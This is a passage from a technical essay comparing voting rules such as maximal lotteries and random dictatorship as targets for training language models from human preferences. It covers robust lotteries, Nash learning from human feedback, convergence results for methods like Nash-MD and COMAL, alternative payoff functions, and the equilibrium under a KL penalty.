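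Brandl and Brandt cite experiments in which people show this pattern and argue that rational choice doesn't require transitive preferences. Anyone who thinks voters should maximize expected utility has little reason to accept the argument.

The table compares the two rules on the axioms so far and on several discussed below.

| | Random dictatorship | Maximal lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Ex post efficiency | Yes | Yes |
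| Population consistency | Yes | Yes |
| Clone consistency | Yes | Yes |
| Composition consistency | No | Yes |
| Condorcet consistency | No | Yes |
| Proportionality | Yes | No |
| Monotonicity | Yes | No |
| Strategyproofness | Yes | No |
| Removing an answer with zero probability changes nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Adding an answer never makes another more likely | Yes | No |

Maximal lotteries are ex post efficient. If everyone prefers a to b, then a does at least as well as b against every answer and better against b itself, so any lottery that includes b loses to the same lottery with b replaced by a.

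### Winner takes all

With two answers, a maximal lottery always outputs the one the majority prefers, even if that majority is only 51 percent. If two voters in a hundred then switch to the other answer, the lottery always outputs that one instead, whereas random dictatorship would shift each answer's probability by only two percentage points.

This makes close contests sensitive to sampling error. If 51 percent of the population prefers a and the developer collects 1,000 independent labels, most labels will favour the other answer about one time in four. Annotator errors that shrink every margin by the same factor, as in the earlier rough model, don't change the maximal lottery if there is enough data. They would change the probabilities under preference matching and the rule based on caps.

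Larger sets of answers don't restore much variety. In simulations with up to 30 alternatives, Brandl and colleagues found that maximal lotteries gave positive probability to fewer than four on average. A policy that followed the rule would usually choose among a few answers, however many different favourites people had. If a hundred voters had different favourites but all ranked d second, the policy would always return d.

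The same feature keeps out extreme minorities, because an answer that loses a majority vote to every other answer has probability zero.

A stranger failure is that moving an answer up in a voter's ranking can make that answer less likely to be chosen. Suppose one of the five voters who rank R, G, B in the eleven-voter profile ranked G, R, B instead. R would then beat G by only 6 to 5, and the maximal lottery would be R 7/9, G 1/9 and B 1/9. If this voter then moves R up to first place, we return to the original profile, and R's probability drops from 7/9 (78 percent) to 7/11 (64 percent).

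This happens because a bigger win over G makes R a more attractive choice for both players in the margin game. B beats R, so B also becomes more useful, and the equilibrium shifts towards B. A voter whose true ranking is R, G, B therefore gains by pretending to prefer G to R.

### Adding an answer

If the eleven voters could choose only between R and B, B would win by 6 to 5 and have probability 1. Adding G raises R's probability from 0 to 7/11, although no voter's preference between R and B has changed.

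*Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) calls a rule *regular* if adding an alternative never raises the probability of an existing one. It shows that maximal lotteries aren't regular, using an example with three voters. With only a and b available, two of the voters prefer a, so b has probability 0. Adding c, which beats a and loses to b, creates a cycle with equal majority margins and raises b's probability to 1/3. Random dictatorship is regular because a new alternative can only take first choices away from existing ones.

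Regularity matters when answers arrive one at a time and the system must either keep its current choice or switch to the newest. Ghasemi and colleagues prove that such a system can follow any regular rule exactly by switching with a suitable probability at each arrival. It can't do this for maximal lotteries, because in the three-voter example it would have to discard b when choosing between a and b, then choose b a third of the time once c arrived.

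These examples seem to contradict other papers on the rule. Lanctot and colleagues list independence of irrelevant alternatives among its properties, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues say that it has this property "in a probabilistic sense". Both papers rely on the Arrow-style theorem, where the condition applies to the group's preferences between lotteries. Among the eleven voters, the group prefers B to R by a margin of 1/11 whether or not G is available. But when G is available, always answering B is no longer the best lottery, because G beats B by 9 to 2.

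The condition therefore does not require the chosen probabilities to stay the same. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also define independence for rules that pick a single winner, under which changing voters' opinions of other answers must never switch the choice between a and b. Maximal lotteries fail the natural extension of this definition to probabilities. If all eleven voters moved G to the bottom of their rankings, the ratio of R's probability to B's would go from 7 : 3 to 0 : 1, even though no voter's preference between R and B had changed.

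The probabilities are still protected in a more limited way. A maximal lottery remains maximal when the developer removes answers that have zero probability in it, or adds an answer that doesn't beat it in expected margin. Only a relevant answer, one that beats the lottery, can disturb it. In the five-voter profile, B beats G, so adding G doesn't change the maximal lottery, whereas under the Borda rule adding G makes R win.

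### An urn that finds the lottery

Computing a maximal lottery by linear programming requires every margin. Brandt and Brandl describe a process that approaches the lottery through single comparisons, without ever recording the margins. An urn contains many balls, each labelled with an alternative, and the initial labels don't matter. Each round has four steps:

1. A randomly chosen voter draws two balls.
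2. The alternative the voter prefers becomes the winner of the round.
3. The voter relabels the losing ball with the winner's name and returns both balls.
4. With a small probability, someone draws a ball at random and gives it a random label.

Let p(a) be the fraction of balls labelled a. Ignoring the random relabelling, the number of these balls changes by approximately 2 · p(a) · Σ p(b) · m(a, b) in an average round. A label tends to become more common if its expected margin against the current contents of the urn is positive, and less common if it is negative. When the urn matches the maximal lottery for the eleven voters, all three expected changes are zero. The random relabelling prevents an alternative from disappearing permanently by chance.

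Brandt and Brandl prove that, with enough balls and a low enough relabelling rate, the long-run frequencies of the winners come as close as desired to a maximal lottery. The contents of the urn are also close to a maximal lottery most of the time. To illustrate this, they simulate ten million rounds with 50,000 balls for an example with twelve voters and four alternatives, where the maximal lottery has probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0.

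Voters can join, leave or change their minds while the process runs, and each needs to answer only one comparison at a time. Training a language model on comparisons is similar. The model generates two answers, an annotator chooses one, and a training update makes that answer more likely. But the urn needs a separate count for every alternative, whereas a language model has to generalize from the texts annotators have seen.

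### Sensitivity to subgroups

Population consistency ensures that a lottery stays maximal when groups are combined only if it is maximal in every group. When groups disagree, the result depends on their relative sizes and can change abruptly as those sizes change. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which users compare three language models. Among both English and Spanish speakers, model 1 beats model 2 and model 2 beats model 3. But model 1 beats model 3 among English speakers, while model 3 beats model 1 among Spanish speakers. Every margin is 0.6.

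If 51 percent of users speak English, the maximal lottery for the pooled data always picks model 1. If 49 percent do, it picks models 1 and 3 with probability 49.5 percent each and model 2 with probability 1 percent. Always picking model 1 also serves Spanish speakers badly, since they prefer model 3 to model 1 four times in five.

Khalaf and colleagues propose *robust lotteries*. The developer specifies a set of plausible margins, for example those of every possible mixture of the groups, and chooses the lottery whose worst expected margin is as high as possible:

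maximize, over p, the minimum of E(p, q) over all opponents q and all margins in the set.

If the set allows any mixture of English and Spanish speakers, the robust lottery picks model 1 with probability 2/3 and model 2 with probability 1/3. It wins at least 40 percent of comparisons against any opponent in either group, whereas model 1 alone can win as few as 20 percent. However, the lottery sometimes gives English speakers model 2, although they prefer model 1.

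They also tested the idea on LMArena, a public website where users compare answers from different models. They divided the votes into four groups by prompt language. The maximal lottery for the pooled votes always picked Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery divided its probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4, and had a substantially higher win rate in its worst group.

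Robust lotteries keep some of the original rule's properties in weaker forms. An alternative gets probability 1 if it loses no pairwise contest under any margins in the set and beats each rival under at least some of them. Adding inferior variants of one alternative doesn't change the probabilities of the others. But a Condorcet winner in the pooled population no longer always wins, as model 1 shows.

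The choice of groups and weights also matters a lot, because the worst case does not depend on a group's actual size. Suppose 999 voters want safe medical advice, one wants dangerous advice, and the developer treats that one voter as a separate group whose weight could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The robust lottery then gives the dangerous advice half the time, compared with 0.1 percent of the time under random dictatorship. If the developer instead assumes that the group's weight is below 50 percent, the robust lottery always gives the safe advice.

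## Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a policy towards a maximal lottery without listing the alternatives. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which estimates the probability that one answer beats another.

### The training game

Munos and colleagues suggest starting with a language model that can already choose between two answers, then fitting it to human labels. With unlimited data, the resulting preference model outputs P(a beats b) for each pair. These probabilities don't depend on how often each answer appears in the comparisons, whereas the reward model fitted to the five voters ranked R above B only if G made up more than a fifth of the samples. With limited data, the preference model is still less accurate on pairs that annotators rarely saw.

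Training then becomes a game between two policies, π and π′. Each draws an answer to the same prompt, and the first policy's payoff is its average chance of winning:

P(π beats π′) = Σ π(a) · π′(b) · P(a beats b), with the sum over all pairs of answers.

The developer looks for the policy with the best worst case:

maximize, over π, the minimum of P(π beats π′) over all π′.

The opponent π′ serves only to train π.

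### Why the equilibrium is a maximal lottery

Consider one prompt with finitely many answers and no KL penalty. Suppose some voters are indifferent between a and b, and write P(a ties b) for their share. The shares who prefer a, prefer b and don't mind add up to one, so the margin is

m(a, b) = P(a beats b) − P(b beats a) = 2 · s(a, b) − 1,

where s(a, b) = P(a beats b) + ½ · P(a ties b) counts a tie as half a win. Now draw a from π and b from π′ and average both sides. Each policy's probabilities sum to one, so the constant doesn't change:

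E(π, π′) = 2 · S(π, π′) − 1.

Here S is the average of s, and E is the expected margin from the previous section. S rises exactly when E does, so both games have the same optimal policies. The maximal lotteries are the policies that achieve the best worst-case expected margin, which is zero. They therefore also solve the game with payoff S, where they guarantee a win rate of one half. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove the same result with matrices. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses the margins as payoffs, so the result follows immediately.

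Counting a tie as half a win is essential. Suppose 30 percent of voters prefer a to b, 20 percent prefer b to a, and 50 percent are indifferent. The maximal lottery always returns a. If the payoff counted only strict preferences, two identical answers would score zero against each other, and the policy with the best worst-case payoff would return the less popular answer, b, 60 percent of the time and a 40 percent of the time.

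Most datasets force annotators to choose, so they don't record ties. Maura-Rivero and colleagues assume that indifferent annotators choose at random. Each answer then gets half the ties, and the recorded share for a equals s(a, b). Showing the two answers in random order corrects for people who always pick the first one, but not for indifferent people who tend to pick the longer one. In the example, if more than 60 percent of the indifferent annotators chose b for its length, the recorded majority would favour b, and so would the trained policy.

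When there are many prompts, the payoff is an average over them. If the policy's distribution can be set independently for each prompt, the game splits into one game per prompt, and the proof applies to each. A neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so it may be unable to produce all these lotteries at once.

### How training approaches the equilibrium

In the simplest method, the policy plays against itself and makes successful answers more likely:

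new π(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(η · P(a beats π)).

P(a beats π) is answer a's win rate against answers drawn from the current policy π, and η is the step size. Game theorists call this rule *multiplicative weights*, and *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) adapts it to language models.

If the policy starts with equal probabilities, the eleven voters' preferences give G a win rate of 56 percent against it, R 53 percent and B 41 percent. The first step therefore favours G, the Borda winner, although G has a probability of only 1/11 in the maximal lottery. As G becomes more common, R does better because it beats G, and then B does better because it beats R, so the policy keeps circling the equilibrium. The convergence theorem covers only the average of all the policies from training, and it assumes the model can carry out each update exactly. To use that average, a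 developer would have to store every version of the model and pick one at random for each request.

*Nash mirror descent* (Nash-MD), the method of Munos and colleagues, avoids this by changing the opponent. In each round, the policy plays against a blend of itself and the reference model:

blend(a) ∝ π(a)^(1 − ητ) · π_ref(a)^(ητ).

The new policy is this blend with each answer reweighted by its win rate against the blend. After T rounds, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the latest policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), so the algorithm doesn't need to store earlier versions. However, the equilibrium is for a game with a KL penalty of weight τ, so it generally differs from the maximal lottery. A smaller τ brings the two closer but weakens the bound, which takes 800,000 rounds to fall to 0.1 when τ = 0.01. The theorem also applies only to *tabular* policies, which have a separate, freely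 adjustable probability for each answer.

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *COMAL*, reach the equilibrium without a penalty by solving a series of games with one. Their method has two steps:

1. Find the equilibrium of the game that penalizes divergence from the current reference model.
2. Make that equilibrium the new reference model, and return to the first step.

COMAL's latest policy provably converges to an equilibrium of the original game, again for tabular policies, even if each penalized game is solved only approximately. In a test with three answers, b beats a and c beats b with 90 percent of the vote, and a beats c with 80 percent, so the maximal lottery gives a and c probability 4/11 each and b 3/11. COMAL converged to this lottery. Self-play preference optimization and two other methods circled and moved away from it, and a method with a fixed reference model converged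 to a different lottery.

The proof assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every answer the starting model could produce. This almost never holds for text, although Liu and colleagues call the assumption mild. Language models normally give every text some probability, but a maximal lottery gives zero probability to any text that everyone ranks below another. The assumption also fails for every profile with a Condorcet winner.

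When there is a Condorcet winner, an inequality from the paper's proof is enough to show that the policy converges to it. In the five-voter profile, each round lowers −log π(B) by at least (P(B beats π) − ½)/τ, where π is the new policy. Since −log π(B) can't go below zero, the total reduction is finite, so B's advantage over the policy, P(B beats π) − ½, must approach zero. This advantage equals 0.1 · (1 − π(B)), so π(B) must approach 1.

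Other methods offer similar guarantees. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, study an "optimistic" version of multiplicative weights whose distance from equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor each round after an initial phase. Their result also requires an equilibrium that gives every answer some probability. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) also proves convergence of the final policy in the original game, but according to Liu and colleagues, the proof requires an exact solution to each penalized game.

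| Method | What converges | Where it converges | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play preference optimization | Average of all policies | Maximal lottery | The model can make every update exactly |
| Nash-MD | Latest policy | Equilibrium with a KL penalty | Tabular policy |
| COMAL | Latest policy | Maximal lottery | Tabular policy; some equilibrium uses every answer |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Latest policy | Maximal lottery | Some equilibrium uses every answer |

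None of these theorems guarantees that a real language model will converge. In practice, the developer samples one answer from the policy and one from the opponent, then estimates the first answer's chance of beating the second. Training makes the first answer more likely if that chance is above one half and less likely if it is below, usually with an adjustment for the KL penalty.

### A test with three colours

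Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the correspondence on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The prompt asked for a favourite colour and named the options. For each simulated population, they generated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly drawing two colours and one voter.

They trained one copy of the model with standard RLHF and another with self-play, both using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In RLHF, an answer's reward was its score from a fitted reward model, while in self-play it was the answer's average win rate against other answers sampled from the same policy.

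| Population | Standard RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Five voters; red, green and blue | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| The same voters without green | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| Balanced three-way cycle | Always green | About one third each |

The first two results match the theory closely. Red has the highest Borda count when green is available, and blue is the Condorcet winner in both cases. Each pair of colours appeared about 680 times in the first test, so sampling error was very unlikely to reverse the 60 percent majority for blue over red.

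The cycle is weaker evidence. All three colours have the same Borda count, so small errors in the reward model decided which one RLHF chose. The even split under self-play is the maximal lottery, but the training setup also favoured it, because Maura-Rivero and colleagues increased a bonus for varied output and made 10 percent of each batch a uniform sample of the colours. Random dictatorship and preference matching would also give each colour one third. The eleven-voter cycle would have been a better test, because its maximal lottery is far from even.

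The experiment shows that training a neural network by self-play can find a Condorcet winner that reward maximization misses, but it avoids most of the difficulties of open-ended text. With only three one-word answers, the model could try each one thousands of times. The payoffs came directly from the recorded vote shares, so no preference model had to score unfamiliar answers. There was also no KL penalty. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model would find good answers among the vast number of possible texts, or whether errors in a learned preference model would lead it to a different equilibrium.

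Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that majority rule remains useful for open-ended text even if no single text beats all others. They appeal to the *Smith set*, the smallest group of answers in which every member beats every answer outside the group. For a request to summarize the French Revolution, the set might contain many good summaries. A maximal lottery never returns anything outside this set. This guarantee is weaker when the set is larger, and in the eleven-voter cycle the set contains every answer.

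### Results on real tasks

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used a larger model, PaLM 2, to compare the summaries. Their best Nash-MD model beat every other model in the comparison, winning 59.8 percent of the time against a standard RLHF model. A model trained by pure self-play won 48.9 percent of the time against the RLHF model, and one trained only to beat the reference model won 14.8 percent. Munos and colleagues warn against concluding that NLHF is better than RLHF, because the two used different learned models and they had not tuned the methods thoroughly.

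COMAL's main test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 64,000 instructions from the public UltraFeedback dataset. An equal mixture of two reward models simulated a population with divided preferences. When the same mixture judged responses to new prompts, COMAL won at least 60 percent of comparisons against each of seven other models. It beat the starting model 90 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for iterative IPO, which trains directly on preference labels. These results are consistent with the theory, since an equilibrium policy is meant to do well against every opponent rather than to beat a weak one by as much as possible.

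COMAL's lead mostly disappeared when GPT-4 was the judge. Llama trained with COMAL scored 53.5 percent on AlpacaEval and 41.3 percent on Arena-Hard, compared with 50.6 and 43.8 percent with iterative IPO. When the starting model was Qwen2.5-7B, COMAL scored slightly below iterative IPO on both benchmarks. Much of COMAL's advantage therefore seems specific to the simulated population used in training. Beating seven existing models also doesn't establish that a policy is near equilibrium. A more convincing test would be to train a new opponent to beat it.

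*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) reports results for a related method, Direct Nash Optimization. Over three rounds, the win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval, adjusted for answer length, rose from 31.7 to 45.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8 to 18.4 percent for Mistral 7B. These gains are large, but reward maximization can also raise a model's win rate against one fixed opponent.

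A developer can instead apply the game after training. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026), the model writes 64 answers, and an algorithm finds the equilibrium among them. The equivalence proof applies directly to such a small set, with the preference model's estimates as the vote shares. In a test with Qwen3-0.6B, this method raised the win rate, whereas Nash-MD training with the same preference model mainly turned losses into draws. However, choosing the sampled answer with the highest Borda score did almost as well as the equilibrium on three datasets. Cases where the two rules disagree may be less common or less important in real data than in constructed examples.

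### When preferences don't fit a reward model

The case for the game is strongest when majority preferences form a cycle. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) say that a reward model captures a population's preferences if r(a) > r(b) whenever a majority prefers a to b. They prove that, if no majority vote is tied, such a model exists exactly when there is no cycle.

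If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, no scores can represent the majority preferences, because they would have to satisfy r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a). If the majority preferences have no cycle, they put all the answers in a single order, and any scores that decrease along that order represent them. The five-voter profile has the order B, R, G, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 work. Training doesn't necessarily find such scores, since fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the same voters' comparisons puts R first.

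Liu, Long and colleagues then ask how likely cycles are if labellers rank the answers at random. They first assume every ranking is equally likely, then let some answers be more popular by drawing rankings from the Plackett–Luce model. With at least three labellers and popularity weights within fixed bounds, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

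They also prove that, without ties, the NLHF equilibrium mixes several answers exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. A single answer is an equilibrium only if no other answer beats it, and without ties that makes it a Condorcet winner. If there is a Condorcet winner, a cycle among the other answers doesn't cause mixing. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with 51 to 53 percent of the vote, so the policy always returns the fourth.

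For m labellers and n answers, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls roughly in proportion to

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. With three labellers this is 1/√n, so a hundredfold increase in the number of answers makes a Condorcet winner about ten times less likely. With many labellers it is close to 1/n. Liu, Long and colleagues conclude that NLHF will usually mix its answers and so preserve minority preferences.

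### Do annotators rank at random?

The theorem applies to a fixed panel of labellers and a growing number of answers, but the training game is meant to represent a population. Pairwise preferences in a Plackett–Luce population fit the Bradley–Terry model, so there are no cycles, and the answer with the highest weight, if unique, is a Condorcet winner. The cycles in the theorem come from polling a few people about a huge number of answers.

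Suppose one answer has a weight of 1,000 and a million others have a weight of 1. In the population, 99.9 percent of people prefer the first answer to any given rival. But if three people rank all the answers, an average of about three rivals will beat it by two votes to one. A developer who played the game with these three rankings would see no Condorcet winner, although the population has an overwhelming one. A preference model that pools labels from many people on similar answers should be closer to the population than to these three people.

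Real annotators also agree far more than the model with bounded weights allows. For example, nearly everyone prefers a coherent answer to gibberish. Random rankings better describe people choosing among many good answers of similar quality, where preferences are weak and majorities are small. The theorem allows some labellers to have arbitrary preferences, but more than half must rank the answers at random. If more than half share the same favourite, that answer is a Condorcet winner.

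Liu, Long and colleagues acknowledge that labellers usually rank only a few answers. They find that with three answers, about 6 percent of all possible divisions of the population produce a cycle. They also cite a cycle documented in a large electorate.

Even two groups can create a cycle if their preferences differ in strength. In an example from *COMAL*, the comparisons of 60 percent of the population follow Bradley–Terry scores of 1, 2 and 3 for answers a, b and c, while those of the other 40 percent follow scores of 5, 3 and 1. Overall, a beats b in 51.4 percent of comparisons, b beats c in 51.4 percent, and c beats a in 53.6 percent. The maximal lottery returns b, the middle choice of both groups, 57 percent of the time. But distinguishing a 51.4 percent majority from an even split with reasonable confidence would take more than 5,000 labels for a single pair. Developers rarely have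 nearly that many, so they could easily miss a cycle of this kind or find one that doesn't exist.

### One answer or many

Without a KL penalty, NLHF collapses to one answer whenever there is a Condorcet winner, just as reward maximization collapses to the highest-scoring answer.

Munos and colleagues present the equilibrium as more diverse and more stable than reward maximization. In their example, one group prefers b to a, a second prefers a to c, and a third prefers c to b. Each group is indifferent on the other pairs. If the first group's share is 1/3 − ε and the others' shares are 1/3 + ε/2 each, the equilibrium returns a and b with probability 1/3 + ε/2 each and c with probability 1/3 − ε. These probabilities change gradually with ε, while reward maximization jumps between always returning a and always returning b as ε passes through zero. The equilibrium's stability depends on the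 cycle, however. With only two answers, it makes the same kind of jump when support for one of them crosses 50 percent.

Mixing doesn't guarantee minorities a fair share either. Four of the eleven voters rank G first, but the equilibrium returns G only one time in eleven. In an example from Liu, Long and colleagues, four answers form a cycle, and the equilibrium returns three of them equally often and never returns the fourth.

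A model's outputs can also vary in wording but all express the same opinion, even when voters are divided. Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer every text that supports a public policy to every text that opposes it, and the other 40 percent prefer the reverse. Voters on each side may disagree about which supporting text is best, so there may be no Condorcet winner and the equilibrium may mix many texts. But every supporting text beats every opposing text by 60 to 40, so the Smith set contains only supporting texts, and the model produces only supporting texts.

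Maura-Rivero and colleagues compare a pretrained model to a random dictatorship in which each person's influence is proportional to how much text they wrote. The comparison is loose, since people don't write only their favourite answers, but such a model may well produce arguments for both sides of a disputed question. If NLHF reached its equilibrium here, the model would produce arguments for only one side, possibly in many different ways.

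## Changing the payoff and adding a KL penalty

In Nash learning, a policy's payoff is the share of voters who prefer its answer to the opponent's. A developer can change the game by using some function of that share as the payoff, or by subtracting a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. The payoff function often changes by accident, because a learned preference model never matches the shares exactly. Adding a KL penalty is standard practice. Either change can affect which voting rule the equilibrium follows.

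### Which payoffs keep majority rule

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, applied a general function Ψ to preference shares in a training objective without a game. Shi and colleagues carried the idea over to the game. Their policy solves

maximize, over π, the minimum over π′ of Σ π(a) · π′(b) · Ψ(P(a beats b)).

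Adding a constant to Ψ doesn't change the solution, so we can set Ψ(½) = 0, which is the payoff when both policies give the same answer. Suppose no two different answers tie. If a majority t prefers a to b, a earns Ψ(t) against b, and b earns Ψ(1 − t) against a. Shi and colleagues prove that each property below holds exactly when Ψ meets the condition beside it for every t above ½. The last two rows assume Ψ is continuous at ½.

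| Property | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| Condorcet consistency | Losing pays less than 0, and winning pays at least 0 |
| Condorcet consistency, and mixing whenever there is no Condorcet winner | Losing pays less than 0, and winning gains at least as much as losing costs |
| Smith consistency | Losing pays less than 0, and winning gains exactly as much as losing costs |

*Smith consistency* means that the policy returns only members of the Smith set, the smallest group that beats every answer outside it.

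The first condition is sufficient. A policy that always returns the Condorcet winner never has a negative average payoff. Any other policy has a negative average payoff against it, so no other policy can be a solution.

For the second condition, suppose there is no Condorcet winner. Each answer then loses to some other answer, so every single-answer policy has a payoff below 0 against some opponent. If a win adds at least as much to the payoff as a loss subtracts, a policy averages at least 0 against a copy of itself. The first player can therefore get at least 0 against any known opponent by copying it. By the minimax theorem, some policy then guarantees at least 0 against every opponent, and that policy must mix answers.

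Violating the second condition can make the policy always return an answer that loses every majority vote. Suppose a, b and c form a balanced cycle, in which each wins one contest by two to one and loses the other by the same margin, and a fourth answer d loses to each of them by 51 to 49. Suppose also that the payoff counts losses double, so Ψ(t) is t − ½ for a win and 2(t − ½) for a loss. Against an opponent that mixes a, b and c equally, each of those three averages −0.056, while d gets −0.02. The policy therefore always returns d.

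Counting wins double instead makes the policy spread its probability over too many answers. Suppose six answers form two balanced cycles, and every answer in the upper cycle beats every answer in the lower one by 51 to 49. The Smith set is the upper cycle, but the policy returns answers from the lower one 35 percent of the time.

Many payoffs satisfy the Smith condition, and they can give very different lotteries. The table shows the equilibrium for the eleven voters under each payoff, in percent. The last payoff is discontinuous at ½, but Shi and colleagues prove separately that it is Smith consistent.

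| Payoff Ψ(t) | R | G | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| t − ½, as in Nash learning | 64 | 9 | 27 |
| log(t/(1 − t)) | 67 | 8 | 25 |
| (2t − 1)³ | 92 | 0.3 | 7 |
| +1 for a win, −1 for a loss | 33 | 33 | 33 |

All three colours are in the Smith set here, so Smith consistency doesn't limit their probabilities. A developer who prefers the first row needs a reason beyond Smith consistency, such as population consistency.

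The log-odds payoff in the second row links the game to standard RLHF. If the population fits the Bradley–Terry model, log(P(a beats b)/P(b beats a)) equals r(a) − r(b). The opponent's score is then a constant subtracted from the policy's average reward, so the policy maximizes reward. Shi and colleagues therefore call the log-odds game a natural generalization of RLHF to other populations. The payoff is infinite when voters are unanimous, as the five voters are about R and G, so a developer would have to cap it.

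### Errors in the preference model

Shi and colleagues also treat the output of a learned preference model as a distorted version of the true shares. On this reading, their first condition means that the policy still finds a Condorcet winner even if the model gets the size of every majority wrong, as long as it puts each majority on the correct side of ½ and assigns exactly ½ to a pair of identical answers. The proof uses only contests that involve the Condorcet winner, so mistakes about other pairs don't affect this result.

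This robustness is limited. A model that estimates 95 percent when the true figure is 60 percent causes no trouble, but one that estimates 49 percent when the true figure is 51 percent can change the winner. The earlier calculations of sampling error showed that such reversals are common when opinion is close.

Smith consistency also requires the preference model's estimates for the two orders to satisfy P(a beats b) + P(b beats a) = 1. True shares always add up to one, but the estimates of a neural network that reads two answers in sequence may not. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use, including the one in the original work on Nash learning, don't guarantee this.

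A small bias towards the answer in first position can greatly change the equilibrium. Suppose 52 percent of voters prefer a to b, and the model adds five percentage points to whichever answer comes first. It then outputs 57 percent for a against b, and 53 percent for b against a. If the developer fixes the value for identical answers at 50 percent, the equilibrium returns a only 30 percent of the time. This happens because each answer now seems to beat the other, so the policy gains by differing from its opponent. If the same bonus also applied to identical answers, it would add a constant to every payoff, and the equilibrium would always return a.

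The developer can easily fix this by querying the model in both orders and using ½ · (P(a beats b) + 1 − P(b beats a)), which gives 52 percent here. This estimate always satisfies the symmetry condition, but it requires twice as many queries. Shi and colleagues suggest building the symmetry into the model's architecture instead.

### Why no payoff of this kind matches preferences

In a Bradley–Terry population, the highest-scoring answer is a Condorcet winner, so the game returns it with probability 1 under every payoff in the first table. A developer who wants a game to produce the preference-matching policy, which is proportional to exp(r(a)), needs a payoff that isn't Condorcet consistent.

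Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff will do. Let π* be the target policy. Under Bradley–Terry, P(a beats b) depends only on the ratio π*(a)/π*(b), so any payoff based on vote shares is a function f of that ratio. They assume that f is smooth, that identical answers always pay the same constant C, and that neither f nor C depends on the target or on the number of answers n. The target must also be the only solution, since a game that pays the same whatever happens has every policy as a solution. The proof has four steps:

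1. If the target is the only solution and uses every answer, it must earn the same average payoff against each opposing answer.
2. With at least five answers, we can move a little of the target's probability from one answer to another and leave the rest alone. The average payoffs against two of the unchanged answers must remain equal. This forces f(x) + x · f′(x) to be constant.
3. The only functions with this property have the form f(x) = k/x + c.
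4. The target's average payoff against b is then c + (C + (n − 1)k − c) · π*(b). For this to be the same for every b, c must equal C + (n − 1)k. Since none of the constants may depend on n, k must be zero. Every payoff is then equal to C, and the solution isn't unique.

The last step also shows how to avoid this problem. If the payoff may depend on n, a developer can set it to −P(b beats a)/P(a beats b) when the answers differ and n − 1 when they are identical. With two answers and a 60 to 40 split, the payoff is −2/3 for the more popular answer against the other, −3/2 for the less popular one, and 1 when the answers match. The only solution returns the popular answer 60 percent of the time. The policy is rewarded for matching its opponent, which favours rare answers to avoid a match. It's hard to see how this would work for text, where n is astronomically large and two policies almost never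 produce the same answer.

Shi and colleagues give another payoff that works for any n, but it requires the target probabilities, which include a normalizing sum over all possible texts that nobody can compute. Shi and colleagues leave open whether a continuous but non-smooth payoff could succeed. They also note that nobody has defined the right target for populations that don't fit Bradley–Terry. First-choice shares would be a natural candidate, but pooled comparisons don't always determine them.

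The theorem also doesn't cover games with a penalty, and matching is possible in some of them. Suppose the population is Bradley–Terry, the payoff is the log-odds, and each policy gets a bonus equal to its own entropy. The opponent's reward and bonus don't affect the first policy's choice, so it maximizes its average reward plus its entropy. This is the preference-matching objective, so the game adds nothing here and has the same problem with gibberish.

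### The equilibrium with a KL penalty

Developers usually penalize divergence from the reference model instead. Munos and colleagues give two reasons: the preference model may be more accurate on answers that resemble the reference model's, and the developer may want to stay near a policy already known to be safe. Their penalized game has the payoff

P(π beats π′) − τ · KL(π, π_ref) + τ · KL(π′, π_ref).

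The game penalizes each policy for its own KL divergence from the reference policy. In equilibrium, neither policy can raise its penalized win rate above one half. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same game and measures a policy's distance from equilibrium by how far below one half the best opponent can push that policy's penalized win rate.

To find the equilibrium, fix the opponent π′. The first policy maximizes

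Σ π(a) · (P(a beats π′) − τ · log(π(a)/π_ref(a))).

Setting the derivative for each answer equal to a Lagrange multiplier makes P(a beats π′) − τ · log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) the same for every answer. The best response is therefore proportional to π_ref(a) · exp(P(a beats π′)/τ). In equilibrium the two policies are identical, so

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(P(a beats π)/τ).

This is the formula for penalized RLHF with a win rate in place of the reward. The win rate depends on the policy π, so π appears on both sides and the equilibrium is a *fixed point* of the formula.

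Only one policy satisfies the formula. If π₁ and π₂ both satisfied it, we could take logarithms, subtract one equation from the other, multiply by π₁(a) − π₂(a) and sum over all answers. The win rates cancel because P(a beats b) + P(b beats a) = 1. This leaves τ · (KL(π₁, π₂) + KL(π₂, π₁)) = 0, which holds only if the policies are equal. The unpenalized game can have several equilibria when answers tie.

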